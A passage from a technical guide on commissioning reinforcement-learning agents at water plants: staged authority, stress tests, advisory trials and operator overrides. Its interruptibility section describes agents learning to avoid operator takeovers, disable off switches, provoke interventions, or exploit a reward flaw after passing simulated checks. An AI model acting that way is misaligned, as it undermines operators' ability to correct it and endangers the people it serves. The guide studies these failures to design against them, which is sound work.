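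Showing only the binding limit could do harm. The outlet reading is above its target of 1.0, and only the limit keeps the agent from using less chlorine. An operator who trusts the analyser may decide that the limit is too strict and lower it. With the suspect-input line, the operator also sees that the reading may be wrong and that they should take a sample before changing the limit.

The influence diagram at the formaldehyde plant found suspect conditions in a similar way. In the first scenario, nitrogen control was in automatic mode but the flow was too low for that mode, and from this conflict the diagram identified a failed control valve. A water plant should run such comparisons in the background and alert operators only when a conflict appears, because every interruption takes some of the attention they also need for alarms.

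### Why an explanation can persuade without being right

An explanation can accurately describe why the policy chose an action and still be wrong about the plant. Suppose the agent also displayed the message "Dose lowered because the residual is above target and demand has fallen." This might be why the policy chose 1.6 mg/L, even though the residual is below target and demand hasn't changed. Software that has only the agent's inputs can at best check whether the explanation matches the policy's reasons.

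An explanation can also fail to reflect the agent's actual reasons for its choice. Engineers often generate explanations separately, with a second model that produces a plausible reason for whatever the first model chose. Srinivasan and Thomason did this openly in their experiment. They had the language model GPT-4o write a supporting explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones, and checked that each explanation supported its answer. Participants could therefore receive a wrong recommendation along with a fluent argument for it.

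People tend to judge the agent's argument for a change by whether it sounds reasonable, because checking it takes effort and often requires information they don't have. "Demand has fallen" sounds reasonable to anyone who has seen the river run clear. A more useful explanation includes the condition that must hold and a way to check it: "This change is safe only if the outlet residual is really 1.3 mg/L. A hand test takes 15 minutes." The operator can then test the claim without having to judge how persuasive the explanation is.

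### Measuring reliance at a particular plant

Trust questionnaires are a weak measure, so it is better to measure what operators do. Participants in the skin-lesion experiment hardly distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and the three ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.93.

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose measuring miscalibration by its cost:

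$$T = \sum_t R(o_t^*) - \sum_t r(o_t)$$

Here $R(o_t^*)$ is the reward from following the best available opinion at decision $t$, and $r(o_t)$ is the reward from the opinion that the team followed. Software that learned which opinion to follow increased rewards by 10–38% on data from earlier experiments, but Henrique and Santos have not tested it with live users. On a real plant, the first sum is also hard to calculate, because nobody sees what the rejected dose would have done.

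A simulator avoids that problem. Suppose operators see 40 recommendations in a drill, 10 of them wrong. They follow 4 of the wrong ones and reject 3 of the 30 correct ones, so $O = 0.4$ and $U = 0.1$. After training to be more sceptical, they follow 1 wrong recommendation but reject 12 correct ones, so $O = 0.1$ and $U = 0.4$.

Whether the training helped depends on how often the agent is wrong in practice. Let $e$ be the share of wrong recommendations, $C_O$ the cost of following a wrong one and $C_U$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Since $O$ fell by as much as $U$ rose, the training pays only if

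$$\frac{C_O}{C_U} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

In the drill, where a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, general scepticism makes sense only if following a bad recommendation does more than 3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If one in 1,000 is wrong on the plant, it has to do more than 999 times as much harm. General scepticism is therefore harmful with a good agent. If the suspect-input line appears only when readings conflict, and one in five of the recommendations shown with it is wrong, the ratio drops to 4. Operators can then reasonably be sceptical whenever the line appears, and the drill should test whether they are.

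## Testing the agent and extending its authority in stages

Drills measure how well operators use the agent's advice and take over from it, but the agent needs testing too. A simulator cannot reveal all of the agent's faults, and a mistake on the live plant can affect the town, so designers extend the agent's authority in stages. The agent first controls a simulator, and engineers then review its decisions on plant data. Next, in advisory mode, operators try its recommendations on the real process. If the recommendations work well, the agent gets direct control within tight limits before it enters routine use.

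### The ENEOS Materials column

The best-documented industrial example is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where an agent controls two valves. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The automation company Yokogawa developed the agent's learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

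The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level. The column is heated partly by waste heat and partly by steam, which costs money, and a change in the weather can upset the balance. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recall trying and failing to automate the valves with conventional control. Operators therefore adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which covers a talk by ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura.

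Sakura's team left conventional control alone wherever it worked. They chose the column because it still needed frequent manual action, had a clear objective and useful data, and offered a worthwhile effect on quality and energy use. The choice also suited testing, because operators who already adjust valves every 15 minutes can try out an agent's advice at nearly the pace at which it will later act.

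The first direct-control test ended a project that had begun in August 2020. The steps were:

1. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained the agent in it.
2. Engineers ran the agent on past operating data. Yokogawa (2022) lists their questions, which included whether the control was stable and what the agent did when problems occurred. If they could not explain its behaviour, or the energy saving was unclear, they went back to training.
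3. For six months, operators reviewed the recommended valve positions and entered the ones they accepted. The checks on live data covered stability, product quality and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the agent's instructions.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the agent controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), with no manual takeover and no off-spec product.
5. After a maintenance shutdown, the agent ran for most of a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. It has now been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reports no problems caused by the model.

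Rule-based limits restricted the agent whenever it had direct control, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could switch the agent off and return to ordinary control. The companies had also planned how staff would respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

During the 35 days, several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask whether they could stop the agent, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The team says the operators are comfortable with it now. But operators who phone before using the off switch may not feel free to use it, and a run without a takeover is then weaker evidence that no takeover was needed. A utility should tell its operators before the trial that they may stop the agent without asking and won't have to justify it afterwards.

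### How much the ENEOS record proves

All of these figures come from ENEOS and Yokogawa and concern a single column. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage. The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control, but a footnote in Yokogawa (2023) limits this to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant may be much smaller.

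The companies' accounts also differ on which model was running. According to the 2023 release, the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, but plant staff said in the interview that a new, more stable version started in April 2022. If the model changed, the 35 days and the following year cover two different policies, and a utility cannot count them as a single record.

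To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes fewer than a given number of errors a year, the plant needs about three divided by that number in error-free years. Even with no errors, 35 days of operation would rule out only rates above about 31 a year. Four years with the same policy throughout would rule out rates above 0.75 a year, which is still not enough to confirm the 0.5 assumed in the example plant's risk calculation. The ENEOS record is therefore good evidence that an agent can do useful work on a real column for years, but the interlocks still have to deal with rare errors.

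A water utility should also allow for two differences. The column needed experienced operators around the clock before the agent was installed, whereas the example plant is unattended at night. A chemical company can usually hold back a bad batch, but under-disinfected water may enter the pipes before anyone tests it.

### Conditions for moving on and going back

The utility should write down the conditions for each step before the first one starts. Once it has paid for the agent and announced the savings, people will find reasons to treat a poor result as a detail. Someone other than the vendor should decide whether the conditions are met. For the example plant they could be:

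| Stage | Move on if | Stay or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The agent handles its share of the event list at least as safely as the fallback | The simulator does not reproduce the plant's measured delays, or the agent fails where the fallback copes |
| Engineering review | Engineers can explain its choices in past storms and faults | The expected saving disappears on plant data |
| Advisory mode | Every rejected recommendation has a known cause, and the period includes a spring melt | Operators keep rejecting advice for the same reason |
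| Limited closed loop | The limits, watchdog and handover have all worked in live tests | The agent requests a dangerous dose, even if a limit blocks it |
| Routine use | (Continue while drills and fallback tests succeed) | The policy, a sensor, the coagulant or the membrane changes |

### In the simulator

"At least as safely" needs a number. The most explicit proposal is DEPLOY-RL, the stress-testing method of Jang and colleagues. Its deployment contract specifies the test distribution, meaning how often each condition occurs. In their experiments, 70% of it was normal operation and 30% was stress. Each simulated run receives a score

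$$f = 1 - \left(0.5\,v + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,\frac{t}{H}\right)$$

where $v$ is the rate at which the agent breaks limits, $c$ measures how bad the worst outcomes are, $t$ is the time it takes to recover and $H$ is the length of the run. A run fails if $f$ is below 0.8, and a policy is unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail.

DEPLOY-RL estimates this risk, $\hat p$, from about 150 runs concentrated near the boundary between success and failure. It approves the policy only if $\hat p + q \le 0.05$, where $q$ is the safety margin. If $q$ is 0.02, for example, it approves a policy with an estimated risk of 0.02 and rejects one with a risk of 0.07. At 0.04 it abstains, and the plant stays on conventional control.

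DEPLOY-RL kept unsafe approvals to 4.4%, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. It reached a definite decision, either approval or rejection, on 88.6% of policies, a rate that Jang and colleagues call coverage.

The method's score is too lenient for drinking water. Suppose a run breaks a limit 10% of the time, has a worst-outcome measure of 0.3 and takes a quarter of the run to recover. Its score is 1 − (0.05 + 0.09 + 0.05) = 0.81, so it passes. If the run lasts a day and the limit is for disinfection, the water is under-disinfected for 2.4 hours. The example plant should fail any run in which such water leaves the tank.

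The margin $q$ can also be less protective than it sounds. To set it, DEPLOY-RL takes 500 policies with known results and gives each the value

$$s = \max(0,\; y - \hat p)$$

where $y$ is 1 for an unsafe policy and 0 for a safe one. It then sorts these values and uses the 451st smallest as $q$. Every safe policy has $s = 0$. If fewer than 50 of the 500 are unsafe, the 451st value is therefore zero, and the method adds no margin at all. The formal guarantee still holds, because it promises only that at most 10% of policies will be both approved and unsafe. When fewer than 10% are unsafe to begin with, approving every one of them would satisfy it. The measured 4.4% is more informative than the guarantee.

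The guarantee also assumes that the candidate is a typical member of the same group as the 500. A vendor who trains 40 agents and submits the one with the best simulated results breaks that assumption, and Jang and colleagues list such selection among the things that invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only the specified test distribution. The share of unsafe approvals rose from 4.4% to 7.2% when conditions differed from that distribution by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%.

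All of this happened in simulation, so passing DEPLOY-RL should qualify an agent for the next test, not for control of the plant. Jang and colleagues recommend a trial in shadow mode.

Plants without a simulator, such as Drayton Valley, have to begin testing the agent with logs. Logs record what happened at the dose an operator chose, but not what would have happened at the dose the agent would have set. These plants need a longer advisory period and tighter initial limits to make up for the missing evidence.

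### Shadow mode and advisory mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives live readings and records what it would do, but nobody carries out its actions. This is an easy way to find software faults, lost signals and absurd doses, and it can be done while the engineering review is under way.

However, a test in which the agent only proposes actions can make it look better or worse than it is, because its proposals never affect the plant. Suppose operators hold the chlorine dose at 2.0 mg/L, the residual is 1.0 mg/L, and the agent's target residual is 0.9 mg/L. The agent proposes a dose of 1.9 mg/L, which would be right. Since nobody applies it, the residual stays at 1.0 mg/L, and the agent may then propose 1.8 mg/L, then 1.7. To avoid this false alarm, engineers should have the agent calculate each proposal from the plant's actual dose.

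The opposite error matters more. An agent that does not allow for the two-hour delay in the contact tank will keep adding chlorine until the residual overshoots, as the untrained recruit did. In shadow mode the agent's doses are not applied, so the overshoot can be detected only in a good simulator or a real trial.

Advisory mode tests the agent on the real plant, with an operator deciding whether to act on each recommendation. At ENEOS, if operators kept to their old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, they assessed about 17,500 recommendations in six months. Water plant operators can't easily match that, because they may change the dose only once a day, while the example agent acts every ten minutes. Martha White of RLCore says in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* that nobody has time to sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate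 every five minutes.

Suppose an operator at the example plant enters one recommendation an hour during an eight-hour shift, seven days a week. That makes about 1,460 recommendations in six months. If none of them is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous actions could still be 3 ÷ 1,460, or 0.2%. At that rate, an agent taking 52,560 actions a year would take 108 dangerous ones. This calculation crudely assumes that the actions are independent, but it shows that an advisory period cannot establish that an agent is safe enough to run alone.

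It is most useful for finding errors that recur, such as a dose that is always too low after a cold night. To show these errors, the log has to include the recommendations that operators rejected and their reasons. If it includes only the results of accepted advice, it describes the agent and the operator together, and the agent will look better than it is. The approval of experienced operators is worth having, but it is weak evidence that an unfamiliar action is safe, and the staff at Yokkaichi say the agent sometimes moves the valves in ways no human would think of.

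An agent that acts hourly is also a different controller from one that acts every ten minutes. If the utility plans to change the interval for closed-loop mode, it should first repeat the simulator tests at the new interval.

### Limited closed loop

Before giving the agent control for a whole day, the utility should test the ways of taking control back. An operator presses the off switch, an engineer disconnects the agent's computer, and someone feeds the control system an old reading. Each time, the fallback should take over without a jump in the dose.

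The first limits can be so tight that the agent can do little harm even if all its decisions are wrong. The example plant could let the agent move the chlorine dose at most 0.1 mg/L from the fallback's dose. If the fallback's dose would achieve its target residual of 1.0 mg/L, the agent could lower the residual only to 0.9, which is above the 0.83 that the permit requires. A band of 0.2 would allow 0.8, which would violate the permit and trip the interlock. The plant can therefore raise the upper limit as the trial goes on but can barely lower the lower one, so most of the chemical savings will have to come from the coagulant.

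Operators can also limit the hours when the agent has control. If the day shift runs from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., the agent should hand over at 3 p.m., because the last water it dosed will reach the outlet analyser at 5 p.m., when someone is still there to deal with any problem. Night operation should come last, if it is allowed at all, because the operator is then 45 minutes away and some official advice opposes unsupervised active control.

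It is best to extend the agent's authority in only one way at a time. If the utility lets the agent run at night, widens its limits and connects a second pump in the same week, nobody will know which change caused a problem.

The utility should also measure the savings at this stage. Comparing this year's chemical use with last year's would not separate the agent's effect from the effect of changes in the river. It is better to assign weeks at random to the agent or to conventional control. Suppose weekly use varies by 10% for other reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of 13%, the figure reported for Drayton Valley, the plant needs about 10 weeks of each. For a saving of 5%, it needs about 63 weeks of each, or nearly two and a half years in total. Under the tightest limits, where the agent can cut a 2.0 mg/L dose by only 5%, the utility should assess only safety and leave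 the savings until later.

The trial should last long enough to include the conditions the agent will meet. ENEOS first tested its agent for 35 days in winter but adopted it only after seeing most of a year of results. At a water plant, a trial run only in winter, when the source is iced over, would show almost nothing about how the agent handles the spring melt.

### Routine use and going back

An agent in routine use still changes. The Yokkaichi staff are building a new model that should hold the column within 2% of its target level, compared with 5% for the present one, and they will return to the present model if the new one does not work. This is sensible, but the new model also has to go through the stages again, though these can be shorter if the limits and the fallback have not changed.

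Agents that keep learning, such as RLCore's, are harder to fit into stages because the tested policy soon changes. The utility can test the learning process by giving a copy of the agent the twelve hours of falsely high analyser readings, followed by correct ones, and measuring how far the dose shifts and how long it takes to recover. If the false readings leave the agent under-dosing for a week, it should not learn on the live plant without a check on each update.

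Some events, such as repeated dangerous errors, should automatically send the agent back to an earlier stage. If the assumed rate of 0.5 dangerous errors a year is right, there is a 39% chance of at least one in the first year, so a single error does not disprove the assumption. The chance of two or more is only 9%, so after a second error the agent in the example plant should go back to the limited closed loop, and staff should redo the risk calculation. After any dangerous error, including the first, the agent should stay off until someone has found the cause and added the event to the simulator tests.

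Switch-offs are harder to interpret. RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, gives the example of a football game, when operators know about a coming rise in load that the agent does not predict. Switching the agent off for that evening is good practice and should not count against the agent. If operators switch it off after every storm because they dislike its dosing, it should return to advisory mode until the utility knows whether the operators' dosing or the agent's is right.

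### Other agents in use

Yokogawa (2025) reports a larger installation at Fadhili, an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator, checked their reliability, and then introduced them in three phases, one part of the process after another. In the initial results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions. The case is good evidence that a plant can extend an agent's authority section by section. The evidence on savings is weaker because the companies were still evaluating the installation when they published these figures.

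Google went through similar stages with data-centre cooling. In 2016 it described software that recommended cooling settings to its staff. Carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, and by 2018 a newer version was controlling the cooling directly, making a new decision every five minutes. The local control system checked each action against the operators' limits, and operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%. The case shows why plants that need frequent decisions move from advisory mode to direct control. It is less useful on safety, because thermometers quickly reveal an overheating server room, while a bad chlorine dose can take two hours to reach the analyser.

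In water treatment, Drayton Valley remains the clearest public example of an agent in closed-loop mode, but no public account describes its commissioning in as much detail as the one from Yokkaichi. Much of the other water and wastewater research is still done in simulation. A utility would add more to the evidence by publishing its acceptance conditions and the results of an alternating trial than by reporting another percentage saving.

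### Products on sale and demonstrations

RLCore launched RLTune at a water-industry conference in 2026. RLTune learns from one or two years of logs and then adjusts chemical doses, pumps or the blowers that aerate wastewater. Based on a simulation, Rao expects savings of 15–20% for a new customer whose power bill is about a quarter of a million a month. Rao expected plant data within two months and would be content with savings of 5%. Rao's caution is justified, because the agent at the Darmstadt factory saved money in simulation but cost slightly more than the existing rules on the real system.

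Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces that CENTUM R7.02, a standard control system with the company's AI functions built in, will go on sale on 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, describes an AI control block that runs inside the field controller, the hardware that also runs the PID loops. Operators follow the block on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. The agent learns in a simulator, and the plant's owner evaluates it before use.

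Building the agent into the controller removes a network connection that could fail, but the plant still needs its watchdog on separate hardware. The new version also includes software that estimates a concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows. The estimate is useful where no analyser exists, but it can't replace a second analyser if it depends on the same faulty sensor as the agent.

According to Le Fil IA, Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975. That figure indicates the number of possible customers, not how many plants use an agent. The performance figures in the article come from Yokkaichi and Fadhili. Because the policy has to be trained for each plant, a new customer would be buying a tested algorithm whose policy had not yet been tested. The customer would still need to go through every stage, though some are easier to skip when the agent comes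 as a function of the control system.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition is at an earlier stage. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a live proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Borouge plans further demonstrations and has yet to assess whether to use the product more widely, although a Honeywell executive presents it as bringing autonomous control rooms "into production". The reported efficiency gains are only potential.

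The product is also meant to do more than adjust two valves. Its software is supposed to detect and resolve abnormal situations for the operator, so that one person can be responsible for more of the plant and less experienced staff can run it. Abnormal situations are rare, and a short demonstration may include hardly any. Before a utility relies on such a product to give its operators more to cover, it should ask how many real abnormal situations the software has handled and what happened in each.

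## Feeding operators' knowledge and corrections back to the agent

Switching the agent off for a football game solves the problem for one evening. Unless somebody gives the agent the fixture list, it will miss the rise in load at the next game too. An operator's knowledge can enter a running agent in four ways:

- **Reward shaping:** the operator changes the reward or cost that the agent optimises.
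- **Action pruning:** the operator removes some of the agent's possible actions.
- **Takeover:** the operator controls the plant for a time.
- **Recorded corrections:** engineers retrain the agent on what operators did.

Developers can give an agent some of the operators' knowledge before training starts. Brandner and Lucia begin with operating recipes that people wrote by hand, and *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of test tasks for power-grid agents, includes rules and safety limits from grid operators. This works for what operators know in advance, but not for what they learn during operation, such as from a phone call.

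### A suspected contamination in Arlington

*A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT* (Grammatopoulou, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2020) is the closest study of such a phone call in a water network. In its scenario, children's clinics in Arlington County, Virginia, admit an alarming number of patients with stomach aches and severe gastroenteritis. The children have nothing obvious in common, so the clinics warn the water utility. Staff take samples, but a preliminary analysis takes several hours and a full one at least a day. No sensor has detected anything. Residents and businesses would object to a shutdown on so little evidence, so the utility wants to keep water away from the suspected areas while it waits for results.

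The study divides the county into 119 neighbourhoods and treats any two that share a border as connected by a pipe. Water has to get from neighbourhood 1, on the bank of the Potomac, to neighbourhood 119, the airport. The costs are based on the number of leaks, the repair times and the expense, taken from records of 1,816 leaks over five years.

The agent uses Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(i,j)$ of the total cost of sending water from neighbourhood $i$ to its neighbour $j$ and on to the destination. At each step it updates the estimate:

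$$Q(i,j) \leftarrow Q(i,j) + \alpha\,\big[R_{ij} + \min_k Q(j,k) - Q(i,j)\big]$$

$R_{ij}$ is the cost of the step and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which the study recommends setting to 1. The agent then recommends the lowest-cost route. It works through the records in windows of 30 and trains for 100 rounds in each window.

The software uses the operator's knowledge in one of two ways. With reward shaping, the operator marks neighbourhoods as dangerous or safe, and the software adds a cost based on these marks to the cost from the leak records, $R = R_A + R_H$. With pruning, the operator can mark neighbourhoods only as dangerous, and the software also removes them from the agent's choices. Either way, the agent recommends isolating the dangerous areas until the test results arrive.

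Grammatopoulou and colleagues report that both methods gave very similar routes, and they prefer pruning because it is less strenuous for the operator. The evidence for this is weak. No operators took part, and a random generator chose which neighbourhoods to mark, so nobody measured the strain. The published routes also come from different windows, the 512th for shaping and the 236th for pruning, with different leaks and marks. The study shows that both kinds of input can change a learned route, but not that operators would mark the right places or that real water would follow the route, since water in a connected network spreads through every open pipe.

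### Why only removal guarantees avoidance

The difference between the methods is easier to see in a network of three nodes than on the county map. Water has to get from A to C. It can go through B, at a cost of 2 for the first pipe and 3 for the second, or along a direct main at a cost of 12. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimates settle at $Q(B,C) = 3$, $Q(A,B) = 2 + 3 = 5$ and $Q(A,C) = 12$, so the agent sends the water through B. A doctor then calls to report illness in B.

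| Operator's input | Cost through B | Cost of direct main | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12 | Through B |
| Adds 5 to the pipe into B | 10 | 12 | Through B |
| Adds 10 | 15 | 12 | Direct main |
| Adds 10, then a leak raises the direct cost to 16 | 15 | 16 | Through B |
| Removes B, same leak | Not available | 16 | Direct main |
| Removes B, direct main closed | Not available | Not available | None |

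If the operator adds a cost to entering B, the agent will still send water through B whenever the alternative has a higher cost. Adding 1,000 would keep the water out of B as long as the direct main was open. With the main closed, the agent would send the water through B at a total cost of 1,005. If the operator removes B instead, the agent has no route when the main is closed, and the operator has to choose between supplying suspect water and supplying none. Removing B guarantees only that the agent won't choose to send water through it. A leaking valve could still let water through B, and the contamination may be somewhere else.

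People also struggle to say how large a penalty should be. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. Small violations of some limits were tolerable, which would normally favour a penalty, but the team found it very hard to get specific penalty values from people. The agent instead samples 100,000 permitted actions, discards those that its model predicts will push a reading over a limit, and picks from the rest. It used about 9% and 13% less energy than the conventional controller at the two sites. This method is a weaker safeguard than removing actions by a fixed rule, because the prediction can be wrong, and the team sometimes had to make manual adjustments.

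The operator at the example plant should therefore use the limits for urgent knowledge. Raising the lower limit on the chlorine dose takes effect at the agent's next step, within ten minutes, while a heavier penalty for low chlorine has no effect until the agent has learned from it. Reward shaping is more useful for lasting preferences that allow some trade-off, such as avoiding frequent pump starts.

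A temporary restriction also needs an end date, or old restrictions will pile up and gradually limit what the agent can do. The Arlington software resets the operator's costs to zero in every window, so a mark lapses unless the operator renews it. This is dangerous when the operator suspects contamination, because the mark could lapse before the laboratory results arrive. At the end date, the control system should prompt the operator to renew or lift the restriction, and keep it in place until someone responds.

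### What a takeover can teach by mistake

Suppose the example agent cuts the chlorine dose from 2.0 mg/L to its lower limit of 1.7 while the water consumes 1.0. An operator notices an hour later, restores the dose, and adds chlorine by hand near the end of the contact tank until the underdosed water has passed. The outlet reading stays at 1.0 mg/L. If the log contains only the doses and the outlet readings, a dose of 1.7 appears to have left a residual of 1.0, when it would have left 0.7 without the chlorine added by hand. An agent that learns from this log is likely to make the same cut again.

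*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this error in robots that learn to pack bags and close pouches. When a person rescues a failing attempt and it succeeds, crediting every step with the success rewards the mistake that made the rescue necessary. The person's sensible correction also gets part of the blame if the attempt still fails. The paper's method logs who was in control at each moment and credits the agent only with what it does after the last takeover. It uses the person's actions as examples for the agent to copy.

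*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers another remedy. The software finds the steps before a human takeover in which the task was going backwards, and lowers their estimated value. On five real-robot tasks, the average success rate rose from 58.0% to 82.5%, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. The method also trains the agent directly to act more like the person, so the lowered value estimates may not explain the whole gain.

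A water plant has to delay the switch in credit between the agent and the operator by the contact time. If the contact time is two hours and an operator sets the dose from 1 to 3 p.m., the outlet readings from 1 to 3 p.m. still result from the agent's doses, and those from 3 to 5 p.m. result from the operator's. Software that switched the credit at the moment of the takeover would get both periods wrong. The log must also record anything the operator did outside the control system, such as adding chlorine by hand.

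### Learning to avoid the operator

Takeovers can distort learning even when the log is accurate. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going out from 1 to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

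Whether this happens depends on a small detail of the learning rule. Q-learning, now written for rewards instead of costs, updates its estimate towards

$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a')$$

while a similar method called Sarsa updates towards

$$r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that actually comes next. If a person forces that action, Sarsa includes the interruption in the value of whatever led up to it. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not anyone allowed the agent to take it.

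Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state example to prove that interruptions can change what Sarsa learns without changing what Q-learning learns. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a state where the reward is 1 per step but a person may interrupt it, which reduces the reward to 0. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, the value of staying is 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and the value of moving without interruptions is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the value of moving falls below 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay, while Q-learning still learns to move.

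A safely interruptible agent is one that, despite interruptions during learning, eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". Q-learning is safely interruptible, and so is Sarsa if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced action.

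At a plant, an agent that avoids operator takeovers could appear to be behaving well. Suppose operators distrust high doses and take over whenever the agent goes above 2.5 mg/L. An agent that learns the way Sarsa does might keep the dose at 2.4 mg/L through a storm that needed 2.8 mg/L. Operators would see fewer reasons to step in, even though the water quality would be worse.

The proof does not cover a real plant, however. It assumes a finite number of fully observable states and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. To allow this exploration, the interruption must sometimes fail while the agent is learning, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. No utility should accept an off switch that sometimes fails. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe in this way.

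Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that an agent's response to changes in its actions depends on which action the update uses. They ran four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky, which made its later moves partly random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, because an algorithm that ignores changes to its actions also ignores damage to itself. Ordinary Sarsa and a method that searches for the highest total reward avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

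In the example plant, the equivalent of the whisky is a worn pump that delivers 1.8 mg/L when the agent requests 2.0. The agent should learn to allow for the wear, so its training data should pair the requested dose with the result. When an operator overrides the agent, the data should instead contain the dose the operator applied. Software can tell the two cases apart only if the log also records why the applied dose differed from the requested one.

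In one experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor tested each policy in a simulation before letting it act on the real task. The method that searched for the highest total reward learned to behave well in the simulation but exploit a flaw in the reward on the real task. Retraining carries a similar risk, so a utility should keep its acceptance tests out of the training data and should not reward an agent for passing them.

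If a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from an operator's interventions, it will keep proposing a dose that the operator has already rejected, so the correction has to reach it some other way.

### What robots have learned from corrections

Most of the research on learning from corrections in 2025 and 2026 concerns robots. In Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues' *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a robot arm learned to insert industrial connectors with 0.2–0.4 mm of clearance within three hours of real-world practice. Engineers had scripted the routine movements, so the agent only had to learn the difficult insertion. The operator held down a button to override the agent's action, and learning was faster when the corrections were short and specific. Force limits stayed active throughout.

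*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examines when and how well people correct an agent. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They rarely reacted to a single bad action and tended to step in once progress had stalled for a while. Their corrections were often worse than a well-trained agent's actions, and the agents that eventually succeeded often used a different approach from the one the person had demonstrated. In a plant, the log therefore has to start well before the override to include the original mistake, and the operator's dose should be treated as evidence about the right dose, not as a target to copy exactly.

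Researchers disagree about what a takeover should be worth to the agent. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method, RLIF, that turns the start of a takeover into a negative reward. The method does not require the person's correction to be a good one, but it gives the agent a direct incentive to avoid takeovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues do the opposite and add a bonus $b$ to the person's corrective actions. In an ordinary agent, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that preceded the takeover, and the agent would learn to provoke the operator. They prevent this by training two estimates:

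$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$Q_{\text{task}}$ never includes the bonus, so the bonus counts only for the corrective step. Success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods. But a water utility would do better to give takeovers no value of their own, because a failure there is more serious than a robot dropping a bag. If the bonus did enter $Q_{\text{task}}$, an agent that provoked or avoided takeovers could harm the town.

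The larger obstacle is the amount of data needed. Teegavarapu and colleagues collected about 40,000 steps of human correction. The example plant has one step every ten minutes, so if its operators override the agent for four hours once a week, they produce 52 × 24 = 1,248 steps a year and would need about 32 years to collect as many. Short corrections also do not suit the plant, because the contact tank has a two-hour delay.

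Operators' overrides on the real plant are too rare to be bulk training data and are more useful as cases to investigate. A simulator can supply some of the missing training data. In Jin, Wang and colleagues' *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026), a simulated robot learned to install windows in three hours of training that included only 12 to 15 minutes of human takeovers. The example plant could similarly record its operators' corrections during simulator drills and use them to train the agent.

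### The procedure after an override

The first step is to record the override while the operator still remembers it. The control system can fill in the time, the readings, the agent's proposed dose and the applied dose. The operator picks a reason from a short list, with room for a sentence of explanation, and adds anything they knew that was not on the screen. The outlet reading and any hand test results go in later. At 3 a.m., a single tap should be enough to log the override, and the operator can add the rest in the morning.

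Next, someone decides what was wrong. An override shows that the operator and the agent disagreed, but not which of them was right.

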